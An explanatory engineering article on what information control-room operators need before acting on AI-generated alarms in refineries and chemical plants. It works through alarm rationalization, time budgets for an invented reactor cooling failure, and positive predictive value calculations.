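# Designing the Information an Operator Needs Before Acting on an AI Alarm in a Safety-Critical Control Room

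## What an AI alarm is and what it asks of the operator

An alarm in a control room signals to an operator that something in the plant has gone wrong and needs a timely response. Traditionally, it goes off when one measurement crosses a fixed limit, such as a maximum tank level. An AI alarm comes from software that has learned patterns from past plant records and compares live measurements with them. It can draw on dozens of measurements at once and warn of an event that has not happened yet. It can also be wrong in ways that are hard for the operator to spot. The operator may have ten minutes to decide whether to act, with little information beyond what a designer chose in advance to show on the screen.

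### The control room and its operator

Refineries, chemical works and power stations run under automatic control most of the time. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and controllers compare each reading with a target and open or close valves to move the reading toward it. In a distributed control system (DCS), these controllers are spread around the site, each responsible for part of the plant, and a network links them to screens in a central control room. An operator at a console there watches one or more process units, changes targets, starts and stops equipment, and radios colleagues out in the plant. Operators spend much of a shift watching, and the job becomes hard when automatic control can no longer handle the situation. Stanton, in *Alarm initiated activities*, a review of how people handle alarms, repeats Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that engineers leave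 to the operator the tasks they cannot or dare not automate.

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), names three engineered systems: process control, alarms and protection. Process control holds the plant within its normal limits. Protection, meaning trips, interlocks and emergency shutdown, stops equipment automatically when a hazard begins to develop. An alarm, unlike the other two, has no effect on the plant until a person responds.

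### What counts as an alarm

When every alarm needed its own lamp and wiring on a wall panel, space and cost limited the number of alarms. On a distributed control system (DCS), an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit, and engineers did so freely. The process industries now have standards for what should be an alarm, mainly ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. *Applying alarm management* (Fitzpatrick, Metzger and colleagues) describes how the 2009 ISA standard was the basis for the first IEC standard, which then informed the 2016 ISA revision.

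Both standards use the same definition, which *When is an alarm not an alarm*, from the safety-engineering consultancy exida, quotes in full. An alarm must be an audible or visible indication to the operator of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition", and the condition must be one "requiring a timely response". exida's *Alarm Management* explains that this excludes a limit that only writes to a log, a message to a maintenance technician, and a report that a valve has closed in normal operation.

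The last part of the definition matters most, because an alarm interrupts whatever the operator is doing, and only the need to act now justifies that. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for every alarm to have a defined response and to be set at a level that gives the operator time to carry it out before the condition escalates. A signal with no defined response takes the same attention for no benefit and pushes signals that do need action further down the list. The standards have other names for messages that are not alarms. An *alert* concerns an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not meet the criteria for an alarm, a *prompt* requests a timely step in normal operation, and a *notice* needs no timely response. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers all three, including those sent to people other than the operator.

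Many model outputs fail this test. For example, a forecast that a bearing will wear out in three weeks belongs with the maintenance planner. A predicted deviation is a borderline case, since nothing has deviated yet. But if the operator has to act now to prevent it, the message needs everything an alarm needs, and it makes sense to treat it as one, whatever the vendor calls it.

### A fixed limit and four kinds of model output

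Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe a basic alarm as a set point, which is the limit, typically with a delay or a deadband. The delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed past the limit for some time. The deadband keeps the alarm on until the reading has come back by a margin, so that it does not switch on and off when the reading hovers at the limit. The operator can check such an alarm against the reading at a glance, but cannot see the cause. In Stanton's example, an alarm signals that a pump has overheated while a tank is filling. The pump may be faulty, the storage vessel may be empty, the supply pipe may be blocked or leaking, or the valve may still be closed.

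CENELEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023), the European adoption of IEC 62682, divides the operator's handling of an alarm into three steps: detect, diagnose and respond. A fixed limit helps only with detection. Models can also help with diagnosis and response, but the more they do, the more of the reasoning is hidden from the operator.

An *anomaly score* measures how much the current readings differ from normal operation. A model might combine the pump's temperature, vibration, motor current and flow, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, before any single reading looks odd. The operator cannot tell from the score which readings raised it or whether the difference matters, since a restart or a new feedstock can also differ from the recent past. Because a score alone implies no particular response, an alarm based on one may not meet the definition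 of an alarm.

A *prediction that a reading will cross its limit* is more definite, such as a warning that the pump will overheat in twelve minutes. But the operator has no visible evidence for it, because the temperature is still normal. A correct prediction and a false one can look identical on the trend display until most of the twelve minutes have passed.

A *diagnosis* gives the operator one cause, such as the closed valve. It doesn't show how close the second candidate was to the first, or whether the true cause was among those the model could return. If the model's training records include no leaks, it may be unable to return "leak" as an answer.

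A *recommended action* ("open the supply valve") can arrive without a diagnosis. The operator then cannot tell what cause the advice assumes or when following it would do harm. If the pipe is leaking, for example, opening the valve feeds the leak. Systems without machine learning can also give such advice. The ISA guidance that Fitzpatrick and colleagues summarise describes an extra layer of logic that analyses abnormal situations and recommends responses. An engineer can look up which hand-written rule produced a recommendation, but a learned model usually has no such rule.

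### A current product

Honeywell launched its Experion Operations Assistant, which runs on the company's own DCS, on 19 March 2026, after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, among others. According to the company, the software predicted alarms in the pilots an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have occurred (Honeywell, 2026). The announcement gives no count of false alarms or missed events.

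The TotalEnergies pilot at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, involves a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy residual oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. When the steam supply falters, pressure dips and a compressor can trip, which shuts down the unit and sends gas to the flare. With some warning, the operator can first cut off steam to less important uses. Honeywell (2025) reports that the system forecast five events, on average 12 minutes ahead. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) identifies them as pressure dips and gives the target warning time as 10 to 15 minutes. In Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), refinery engineer Thomas Klein puts the warning at 10 to 18 minutes and says that working operators had acted on at least two of the alerts.

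Klein also reported an accuracy of about 75% for each of two other models in the pilot. The refinery gave up the first, which predicted drum levels, because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model. It sees strong potential in the second, which indicates when the heater tubes need cleaning and whose outputs closely matched the operators' experience. The same accuracy was evidently more useful for deciding when to clean the tubes than for deciding when to switch drums.

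None of these accounts reports how often the steam model falsely warned of a dip or how many dips it missed. Without those numbers, nobody can know how much to trust the next warning.

### Comply, ignore or check first

An operator can comply with any alarm, ignore it, or check first. Stanton divides the responses slightly more finely, based on what working control desk engineers reported about their own practice. They accept the alarm, make a quick judgement, and then ignore it, monitor the situation, deal with it superficially, or investigate. Monitoring and investigating are both forms of checking. Dealing with it superficially is a quick form of compliance, and the engineers admitted to trying it "just to see what happens" even when they suspected a deeper problem.

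On the coker, an operator who complies with a false warning cuts off steam users unnecessarily, while one who ignores a true warning risks the compressor. Checking the warning uses some of the roughly ten minutes the operator needs to respond, and it is possible only if the display shows information to check it against.

### Four outcomes, and the numbers that follow from them

An alarm system can produce two kinds of correct result and two kinds of error. The table gives invented counts of each for a steam model that has run for a year, with each of the 8,760 hours counted as one case.

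| | The event is real | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm raised** | Hit (9) | False alarm (11) |
| **System silent** | Miss (3) | Correct rejection (8,737) |

The *hit rate* is the share of real events for which the system raises an alarm: 9 of 12, or 75%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of normal situations in which the system nevertheless raises one: 11 of 8,748, or about 0.13%. Developers like to quote this pair, but both start from knowledge of what really happened, which is exactly what the operator lacks. The operator knows only whether the alarm is on. Two other quantities start from there:

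- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the probability that the event is real, given that the alarm has been raised: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), here 9 of 20, or 45%.
- *Negative predictive value* (NPV) is the probability that nothing is wrong, given that the system is silent: correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses), here 8,737 of 8,740, or 99.97%.

In this example, a model with a false alarm rate of about one in 800 is wrong in more than half of its alarms because the event occurs in only 0.14% of hours. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how often the event occurs as well as on the model. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this model is right in 99.84% of hours, while a model that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.86%.

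Filling in such a table for a real plant presents two difficulties. First, time without an alarm has no natural unit for counting. If the engineer counts ten-minute periods instead of hours, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.02% with no change in the model, while the PPV stays the same. The second difficulty applies only to predictions. If the operator cuts back steam use and no dip follows, the record alone may not show whether the response prevented a dip or none was coming.

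*Compliance* means that the operator makes the response an alarm indicates. *Reliance* means that the operator doesn't act or check while the system is silent, for instance no longer glancing at the steam pressure because they expect the assistant to warn of a dip. Positive predictive value (PPV) measures how far compliance is justified, and negative predictive value (NPV) does the same for reliance. A system can have a high NPV and a low PPV, so an operator can have good reason to rely on its silence but doubt its alarms.

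### The shutdown system behind the operator

If the operator ignores an alarm, or the alarm never comes, this does not normally lead straight to an accident, because a protection system can shut the equipment down automatically. In the process industries this is usually a *safety instrumented system*, made up of sensors, logic and valves. At Port Arthur, the consequence of a missed warning was therefore typically a compressor trip, with the flaring, fines and lost production that follow, rather than an accident. The operator has this backup only where the protection system covers the hazard in question, and where one failed sensor cannot both give the model a false reading and disable the shutdown.

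Some plants also count the operator's response as a safety measure in its own right. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as one function, and sorts such functions by how much they reduce risk. A function that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 (it fails on at least one demand in ten) has low integrity, but still needs more documentation, training and testing than a general alarm. Above a factor of 10, the function counts as a safety instrumented system, and good practice for such systems applies.

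An AI alarm has trouble reaching the higher class because, when the operator's response depends on the alarm, the function fails at least as often as the model misses an event. The invented steam model misses 3 of 12 events, so it reduces risk by a factor of at most 4, even if the operator never errs. To exceed a factor of 10, a model would have to catch more than nine events in ten, and the operator could make almost no errors. Until a plant can demonstrate this performance, the prudent course is to add the AI alarm as an early warning and keep the fixed-limit alarm and the automatic trip in place.

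### What the designer can supply

Around the bare signal, a designer can put some or all of the following:

- the response that the situation requires, and the time left to make it;
- how often alarms of this kind prove right, and how far the operator can depend on silence;
- how uncertain this particular alarm is;
- its *provenance* (the sensors, data, model and model version that produced it), the reasons behind it, and *alarm validity information*, meaning other data against which the operator can check whether it is true;
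- what happened after earlier alarms of the same kind, including what the operators did;
- a recommended action.

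## Working out what the operator must decide and how long there is

Which of these items the operator needs depends on the decision and the time left to make it. Engineers should work out both before anyone designs the display, or it will tend to fill up with whatever the model produces. Alarm rationalization, a procedure process plants already have, helps with this, and human-factors researchers have developed two fuller methods for finding out what a person has to know. None of the three shows whether the operator has time to obtain the information, so the designer also needs a time budget.

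### A reactor with failing cooling

A chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat serves as an example here; the plant and all its numbers are invented. Cooling water flows through a jacket around the vessel and carries the heat away. If the cooling weakens, the contents warm up, which speeds up the reaction and releases still more heat. A conventional alarm sounds at 85°C, and at 95°C a protection system shuts the reactor down.

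The plant has added a model that combines water flow, jacket temperatures, the pump's motor current and other measurements. It now raises an AI alarm indicating that cooling is failing and that 12 minutes remain before automatic shutdown. The reactor temperature is still normal.

The operator can reduce the load by cutting the feed, which takes 3 minutes to have an effect, so that the reaction produces less heat. Before deciding, the operator can look at a trend (a graph of a measurement over time), which takes 1 minute, or radio a colleague to inspect the pump and valves, which takes 8 minutes. Reducing the load for a false alarm wastes production, and failing to reduce it for a true one lets the reactor shut down.

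### Rationalizing the alarm

In alarm rationalization, a team reviews each proposed alarm, decides whether to keep it, and records what the operator should know about it. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a white paper from a control-system vendor, recommends a team of process and control engineers, preferably two operators from different shifts, and an independent facilitator. For an AI alarm, the team also needs someone who built the model and knows what data it was trained on.

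The team first decides whether the alarm is justified. Any alarm must indicate an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. Emerson also requires that inaction has consequences, that the alarm is relevant in the plant's current state, and that no other alarm signals the same condition. The reactor's AI alarm does not clearly meet the last requirement, since the 85°C alarm will signal the same failure later. Emerson's rule for duplicates is to keep only the best indicator, but here the plant should keep both, with the conventional alarm as a backup in case the AI misses an event. The team should record this reason, or a later review may delete one of the alarms as redundant.

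The remaining entries follow roughly the order in Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, from another vendor.

*Consequence.* The team writes down what happens if nobody acts. Emerson advises counting only the direct consequence and assuming that other protection works, so the entry here is an automatic shutdown, not a runaway reaction. The team can do this easily when the model predicts a named event, but it is close to impossible when the model gives only an anomaly score. The City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standards* (2022), written for a water utility, also covers the consequence of incorrect action, which is well worth copying for AI alarms because operators will sometimes act on false ones.

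*Cause.* For the 85°C alarm, experienced operators can list the likely causes from memory: a failed pump, a blocked strainer, or a valve that has drifted shut. *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, from the engineering consultancy E2G, notes that the cause and response entries rely heavily on such people. But nobody has experience of a new model's alarms. The list of causes for such an alarm must also include ones unrelated to cooling, such as a drifting flow sensor or a product grade missing from the training data. The list is hard to complete because a learned model can raise the same alarm for many different combinations of readings.

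ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016) describes a similar difficulty at new plants, where the team has no alarm history. It suggests using operators from comparable processes and, in some cases, rationalizing alarms again once the plant has run for a while. With an AI alarm, the team can build up examples without waiting, by running the model on stored plant data that was not used to train it, collecting the alarms it would have raised, and asking operators to explain each one.

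*Confirmation* is the method of checking that the alarm is true. For an alarm at 85°C, a second thermometer is enough. For the AI alarm, the team has to find earlier evidence, such as a falling water flow.

Emerson does not count acknowledging an alarm, watching the control system work or writing in a logbook as a response, because none of these affects the event. "Investigate" is an inadequate response entry for an AI alarm for the same reason. The team has to write down what the operator does after investigating. Depending on the cause, the operator may need to start the standby pump, open the valve or call an instrument technician. If the cause is still unknown, the sensible entry is to reduce the load, because this helps with any real loss of cooling.

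Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* gives the basic comparison between the time available before the consequence and the longest time an operator takes to respond. The team estimates the available time once for a conventional alarm, but an AI alarm may come with 12 minutes left on one occasion and 5 on another.

Teams usually read an alarm's priority from a matrix of severity against available time, with bands such as under 5 minutes and 5 to 15 minutes. An alarm whose available time varies may therefore need a priority that changes with it. The matrix also leaves out the chance that the alarm is false. Emerson calls it a waste of time to ponder how probable an alarm is, and tells teams to accept that it can happen. That is reasonable advice about how often an alarm will sound, but how often an AI alarm is right when it sounds is a separate question. Two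 alarms with equal severity and equal time get equal priority even if one is right nine times in ten and the other twice in ten. The team should record the positive predictive value (PPV) as an extra entry.

### Goal-directed task analysis

Rationalization produces a list of causes and responses, but not the information an operator needs to choose among them. Goal-directed task analysis, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed for designing displays that support situation awareness, starts from that choice. An analyst asks experienced operators what they are trying to achieve, which decisions this involves, and what they would ideally want to know for each decision, regardless of what their current screens show. The analyst arranges the answers in a tree, with goals at the top, decisions below them, and the information for each decision at the bottom. Other operators then correct the tree.

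The information comes in three levels. For the decision "should I reduce the load now?", they might look like this:

- *What must the operator perceive?* The water flow, the water temperature entering and leaving the jacket, the reactor temperature and the feed rate.
- *What must the operator understand?* Whether the water is removing less heat than the reaction produces, and whether the readings agree with one another.
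- *What must the operator anticipate?* When the reactor will reach 95°C if nothing changes, and what will happen to that time if the feed falls.

The second level often reveals something that no instrument measures, such as the heat the water removes. That heat is proportional to the water's flow multiplied by its temperature rise across the jacket. An operator could multiply the two readings, but the display should do it and plot the result beside the heat the reaction produces.

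The method produces a list in which every item serves a decision, and it can reveal information that the plant does not yet collect. Its main weakness here is that the list does not show how long each item takes to obtain, so a reading on the screen and an inspection that takes 8 minutes are listed in the same way. Lists also grow long, because an expert asked what would help can nearly always think of something more. Operators can explain what they need to know about cooling, but they may not think to ask whether the model was trained on data from the product now in the reactor, so the analyst has to add such questions about the model.

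### Cognitive work analysis and the decision ladder

Cognitive work analysis, which grew out of Jens Rasmussen's research in Denmark, starts from the plant and the work it requires. Two of its stages matter most here.

The first is work domain analysis. The analyst describes the plant at several levels, from its purposes down to its equipment, and links each item to what it is for and what makes it possible. For the reactor, the purpose is to make product safely. That depends on a balance between heat produced and heat removed, which depends on water circulating, which depends on a pump and a valve. Hilliard and colleagues link the equipment of electricity grids to high-level objectives in this way, in an analysis reviewed in the 2025 framework by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (described below). The method also covers faults nobody has listed. A failed pump, a fouled jacket and a hidden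 leak all upset the heat balance, so a display of the balance helps with each.

The second is the analysis of decisions, for which Rasmussen developed the decision ladder. Stanton, following James Reason, describes eight stages in which the operator becomes alert to a problem, observes data, identifies the state of the plant, interprets it, evaluates it, selects a goal, selects a procedure and carries it out. People seldom go through all eight. An operator who recognises a familiar pattern may go straight from a few readings to an action. In Reason's view, Rasmussen's main contribution was to chart these shortcuts, which are efficient in the situations where they were learned but can be wrong in others.

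This makes the ladder especially useful for AI alarms, because each kind of model output puts the operator on a different rung. An anomaly score only alerts the operator. A diagnosis gives the operator an identified state without the observation that normally comes first, and a recommended action takes the operator straight to the procedure. For each skipped stage, the designer can work out what the operator would have learned there and provide a quick way back to it. For example, if the alarm says "pump failing", the operator should be able to bring up the pump's motor current from the alarm in one step.

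A full cognitive work analysis takes specialists a lot of effort. Stanton also reports Lisanne Bainbridge's criticism of Rasmussen's wider scheme, which sorts behaviour by whether people use skill, rules or knowledge. She considered it oversimplified and warned that applying it strictly could lead to displays that serve only limited purposes. The analysis also has a gap for AI alarms. Its work domain is the plant, so it includes a drifting sensor or an outdated model only if the analyst treats the model as equipment that can fail. Like the tree of goals, the ladder does not show how much time is available.

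A plant with hundreds of critical alarms will need a quicker method. Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* describes a consultancy's review tool that reduces the stages to four (identify the signal, diagnose the cause, determine the response, execute it) and provides questions for each. The questions come from general alarm guidance, so a team using the tool for an AI alarm would have to add questions about the model.

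### How the division of work changes the list

If the model can act as well as raise the alarm, the operator needs to know different things. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of dividing the work between the operator and the AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic.

Under *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest options, but a person carries out every action. The reactor's control room works this way, and the operator needs to see the evidence, the options and how much time is left.

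Under *joint human-AI decision-making*, the operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. The framework therefore requires two-way communication about who is doing what, when and how. If the reactor model could trim the feed itself, the temperature might stay normal while the cooling was failing, and the operator could not detect the failure from the temperature trend. The display would have to show what the model has changed, what it will change next and how to stop it. The model would also need to detect the operator's actions, such as starting the standby pump.

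Under *full AI-based control*, the AI runs complete functions that the operator starts and combines. Ideally the operator never intervenes, but after a fault they must be able to take over detailed control. The reactor operator therefore needs to see the limits within which the automatic function works, how close it is to those limits, and the current position of every valve it has been moving. Taking over also takes time, which the designer has to subtract from the time remaining.

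The framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues illustrate it with GridOptions, a tool already in use in a grid control room, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. GridOptions supports only the first arrangement and still lacks a measure of its own uncertainty. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that it should prove reliable before it moves to the others. They also suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. That suits a tool that works up to 24 hours ahead, but the reactor operator, with 12 minutes left, has no time to explore alternatives.

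### The time budget

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, calculate the *process safety time*, the time from the alarm to the hazardous event, as follows:

process safety time = (value at the hazardous event − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

The reactor operator's deadline is the automatic shutdown at 95°C, which comes before the hazard itself. If the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, the conventional alarm at 85°C leaves (95 − 85) ÷ 2 = 5 minutes. The temperature may rise faster as the reaction speeds up, so Akintoye and Harrow check the formula against a dynamic simulation of the plant.

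The formula does not work for the AI alarm because the reactor temperature has not started to rise. The rate of change is about zero, so the calculated time is not useful. The 12-minute estimate has to come from the model's forecast or a simulation, and either can be wrong.

The operator has only part of that time to act. EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, defines *Operator Response Time* as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required to prevent the consequences. Reducing the load takes 3 minutes to have an effect, so the operator must start by minute 9.

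| Minutes (invented) | AI alarm with 12 left | Alarm with 5 left |
|---|---|---|
| Until automatic shutdown | 12 | 5 |
| For the load reduction to take effect | 3 | 3 |
| **Left to notice, check and decide** | **9** | **2** |
| Left after looking at one trend | 8 | 1 |
| Left after a trend and then a field check | 0 | not possible |

Even with 12 minutes, checking the trends first and then sending a colleague leaves no time to decide. The operator has to radio the colleague at once and look at the trends while waiting. The answer then arrives at minute 8, with 1 minute to spare. If the alarm message suggests a field check only after the operator has opened two screens, the suggestion comes too late.

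The forecast's error can remove that minute. If shutdown is actually 10 minutes away, the operator must act by minute 7, but the colleague does not report back until minute 8. The designer should therefore base the budget on the early end of the forecast's range, not the middle.

The operator may also be busy with other work when the AI alarm sounds. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) gives the example targets in the ISA-18.2 standard, where an average of about 6 alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. Those rates allow 10 and 5 minutes per alarm, so a cooling alarm that takes 9 minutes uses nearly all the time available for one alarm at the acceptable rate. Stanton describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people dealing with one fault would not act on another, though he does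 not say whether they were working operators. A reactor operator dealing with another problem may well get to the AI alarm several minutes late.

Twelve minutes is too short, by the industry's usual guidance, for an alarm to count as a safety measure in its own right. Akintoye and Harrow cite a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes from EEMUA's alarm guide. They simulated three hazards at a xylene column, found that the time to respond was well below that minimum in all three, and concluded that alarms would not be effective protection there. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) assumes that an operator responds successfully 90% of the time only if, among other conditions, more than 20 minutes are available. The reactor's AI alarm can save production, but the plant should not count on it for safety.

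### What the reactor operator needs to know

Combining the decisions with the time available gives the designer a starting list. "At once" means the information comes with the alarm and the operator only has to read it.

| Question | Information | Source | Time needed | With 12 minutes left | With 5 minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have? | Time to shutdown, and latest moment to reduce the load | Model forecast and shutdown limit | At once | Yes | Yes |
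| Is cooling really failing? | Heat removed by the water against heat produced | Trend | 1 minute | Yes | Yes, but little else |
| Could a sensor be wrong? | Water flow against the pump's motor current | Trend | 1 minute | Yes | Only if on the same screen as the heat trend |
| Does the model know this situation? | Whether the current product and feed rate were in its training data | Model record | At once | Yes | Yes |
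| What has failed? | State of the pump, strainer and valve | Colleague in the plant | 8 minutes | Only if sent at once | No |
| What should I do? | How far to cut the feed, and what else that affects | Rationalization record | At once | Yes | Yes |
| Is it working? | Reactor temperature after the cut | Trend | 3 minutes for the effect, then 1 to look | Yes | Only if the cut comes within 1 minute |

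With 5 minutes left before shutdown, the field check would take too long. Checking a second trend on a separate screen would use up the last minute for deciding. The designer can add an instrument, such as a position sensor on the valve, that supplies part of what the colleague would have seen. The designer can also put the two comparisons side by side so that the operator can make both at a glance. The colleague should still go, because someone has to find and repair the fault, but the operator cannot wait for the colleague's report before reducing the load.

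The response therefore has to vary with the time left, and the team can set the time limits for each response during rationalization. A field check followed by a load reduction takes at least 11 minutes, and a look at one trend followed by a load reduction takes at least 4, not counting time to think. With 3 to 4 minutes left, the operator can prevent the shutdown only by reducing the load without checking anything. With less than 3 minutes left, reducing the load is too late to prevent the shutdown, so the alarm should tell the operator to prepare for it. The alarm has to show a running countdown, because an operator who reaches it 7 minutes late and still reads "12 minutes" will send a colleague on a check that cannot finish in time.

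## Calculating how often an alarm will be right

The rationalization team needs a positive predictive value (PPV) for the reactor's AI alarm before the model has raised any alarms in service, so the team has no record of right and wrong alarms. It can instead calculate the PPV from the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is how often the real event occurs. As with the steam model, the PPV can be low even when the false alarm rate is low. Whether a low PPV matters depends on how harmful a needless response is compared with a missed fault.

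### From the hit rate to the PPV

Suppose the reactor runs for all 8,760 hours of the year and its cooling fails in 4 of them, with each hour again counting as one case. The model has a hit rate of 0.95 and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of normal hours. In a year it produces:

- 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 hits
- 8,756 × 0.005 = about 44 false alarms

The PPV is 3.8 ÷ (3.8 + 43.8), or about 8%. More than nine alarms in ten are false.

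For the general formula, let *h* be the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate. A real event and an alarm coincide in a share *h* × *b* of all cases, and a false alarm occurs in a share *f* × (1 − *b*). Therefore:

PPV = (*h* × *b*) ÷ (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the odds form, which makes the effect of the base rate easier to see:

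odds that the alarm is real = (*h* ÷ *f*) × (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*))

For the reactor, *h* ÷ *f* is 190, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a cooling failure by 190. The odds before the alarm were 4 to 8,756, or 1 to 2,189, so the odds after it are still only about 1 to 11.5.

| Change to the example | Hits a year | False alarms a year | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 43.8 | 8% |
| Hit rate rises to 1 | 4 | 43.8 | 8% |
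| False alarm rate falls to 0.05% | 3.8 | 4.4 | 46% |
| 20 faults a year instead of 4 | 19 | 43.7 | 30% |

Catching every fault would hardly change the PPV. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the PPV to 46%, but more than half the alarms would still be false.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the base-rate argument about warnings for car drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They noted that systems with high detection rates and low false alarm rates already existed, but because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of warnings would be true.

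The US Federal Aviation Administration's Conflict Probe, an air traffic control tool, predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, calculated its performance on about 11,000 aircraft encounters in Chicago's airspace. When flights that had strayed from their routes were left out, the hit rate was 98.9% and the false alarm rate was 5.3%. The PPV was 24.5%, or about three false alerts for each true one.

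The false alarm rate in such a study depends on which harmless cases the analysts include. This study counted any two aircraft within 30 nautical miles horizontally and 5,000 feet vertically of each other as an encounter, and many such pairs would not concern a controller. Rein and colleagues warn that counting only the relevant pairs could make the false alarm rate much higher. The PPV would stay the same. However, it depends on the number of conflicts, and the analysts had shifted recorded flights in time to create enough of them. A plant that takes a PPV from a vendor's test should ask how often the event occurred in that test.

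### When a false alarm is worth acting on

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, C_f the cost of acting needlessly, and C_m the net loss that acting avoids when the event is real. On average, acting gains *p* × C_m and costs (1 − *p*) × C_f. It is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the cost, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

Suppose that reducing the reactor's load for a false alarm costs £20,000 in lost production, and that reducing it for a real failure saves £1,000,000. The action threshold is then 20,000 ÷ 1,020,000, or about 2%. An alarm that is right 8% of the time is well above that threshold. If the operator acts on every alarm, the plant gains about £61,000 per alarm on average, even though most of the load reductions are unnecessary.

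C_m is a net figure, so it depends on how often the load reduction works. If a shutdown costs £1,020,000 and the reduction costs £20,000 whether or not the alarm is real, the net saving is £1,000,000 when the reduction always prevents the shutdown. If it works only four times in five, the saving falls to £796,000 and the threshold rises to 2.5%. With less than 3 minutes left, a reduction comes too late, so no probability is high enough to justify it.

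Where the possible loss is very large, the threshold can be far below 2%. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) had experts review 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African air traffic system over 11 months. The experts judged 313 of them false, so the PPV was about 0.6%. Responding to every such alert would still be worthwhile if ignoring a real one does more than about 157 times as much harm as a needless response, which is easy to believe when the possible loss is a mid-air collision.

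The formula treats each alarm separately, however, so it leaves out how 313 false alerts affect a controller's readiness to respond to the next one, which the next section covers. It also assumes that the plant can put a price on the consequences. This is reasonable for the reactor because the automatic shutdown protects people and the operator is protecting production. Where the operator's response protects people directly, the plant's safety requirements should take priority over an average saving in money.

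### When a check is worth its time

The operator can also check first. A check saves money by clearing false alarms, and loses money when it leads the operator to miss a real event, either because the result was wrong or because it came too late. If *s* is the share of false alarms that the check clears and *m* the share of real events missed because of it, then compared with acting at once:

gain from checking = (1 − *p*) × *s* × C_f − *p* × *m* × C_m

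Suppose that checking the trend of heat removed against heat produced leads the operator to dismiss 90% of false alarms and 5% of real failures. With a PPV of 8%, the check saves an average of £16,560 per alarm by avoiding needless load reductions and loses an average of £4,000 through missed failures. It is worth a minute of the operator's time unless it causes the operator to miss more than about 21% of real failures.

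The field check takes 8 minutes. Even if the colleague is always right, the answer will sometimes come too late because the forecast was optimistic or the operator started late. If that happens in 30% of real failures, the check saves £18,400 per alarm but loses £24,000. In that case, the operator should reduce the load first and let the colleague find the cause afterwards.

With the better model, whose PPV is 46%, the same look at the trend is no longer worthwhile, because it avoids £9,720 per alarm but loses £23,000. By Bayes' rule, a reassuring trend lowers the probability of a real failure from 46% to about 4.5%. That is still above the 2% action threshold, so the operator should reduce the load whatever the trend shows. With a PPV of 8%, a reassuring trend lowers the probability to about 0.5%, and the operator can safely leave the load alone. A check before acting is worth making only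 if one of its possible results would change the action. The more reliable alarm therefore needs a different display, one that puts the load reduction first.

Checks can also make an alarm useful when the failure is too unlikely to justify acting on the alarm alone. When the probability of failure is 1%, reducing the load at once costs more than it saves, but checking the trend first and acting only if it confirms the failure gains about £7,500 per alarm.

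All these figures assume that the check and the model make their mistakes independently. If a drifting flow sensor caused the false alarm and also feeds the trend, the trend will confirm the alarm, and *s* for that kind of false alarm is close to zero. The designer should look for evidence from a different instrument, such as a reading of the pump's motor current.

### Why a model's score is not a PPV

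The PPV of 8% is an average over all the model's alarms, and some alarms will have stronger evidence behind them than others. Many models attach a score between 0 and 1 to each output, but a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of a fault, so showing it to the operator that way could be misleading.

An anomaly score is not a probability, and scores that are meant as probabilities reflect how common faults were in the training data. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a public data set for plant fault detection in which 30% of the 672,530 examples are anomalies. If faults were that common at the reactor, the model with a PPV of 8% would have a PPV of 99% with the same hit rate and false alarm rate.

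Developers often deliberately make faults more common in the training data than they are in real operation. A model trained on 4 fault hours and 8,756 normal ones can score well by hardly ever predicting a fault, so developers discard normal examples, repeat fault examples or generate artificial fault examples until the two groups are about equal. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for generating such examples, explains that the model then learns the wrong base rate and gives the rare event too high a probability. None of the 71 empirical studies it covers reported whether the probabilities were right.

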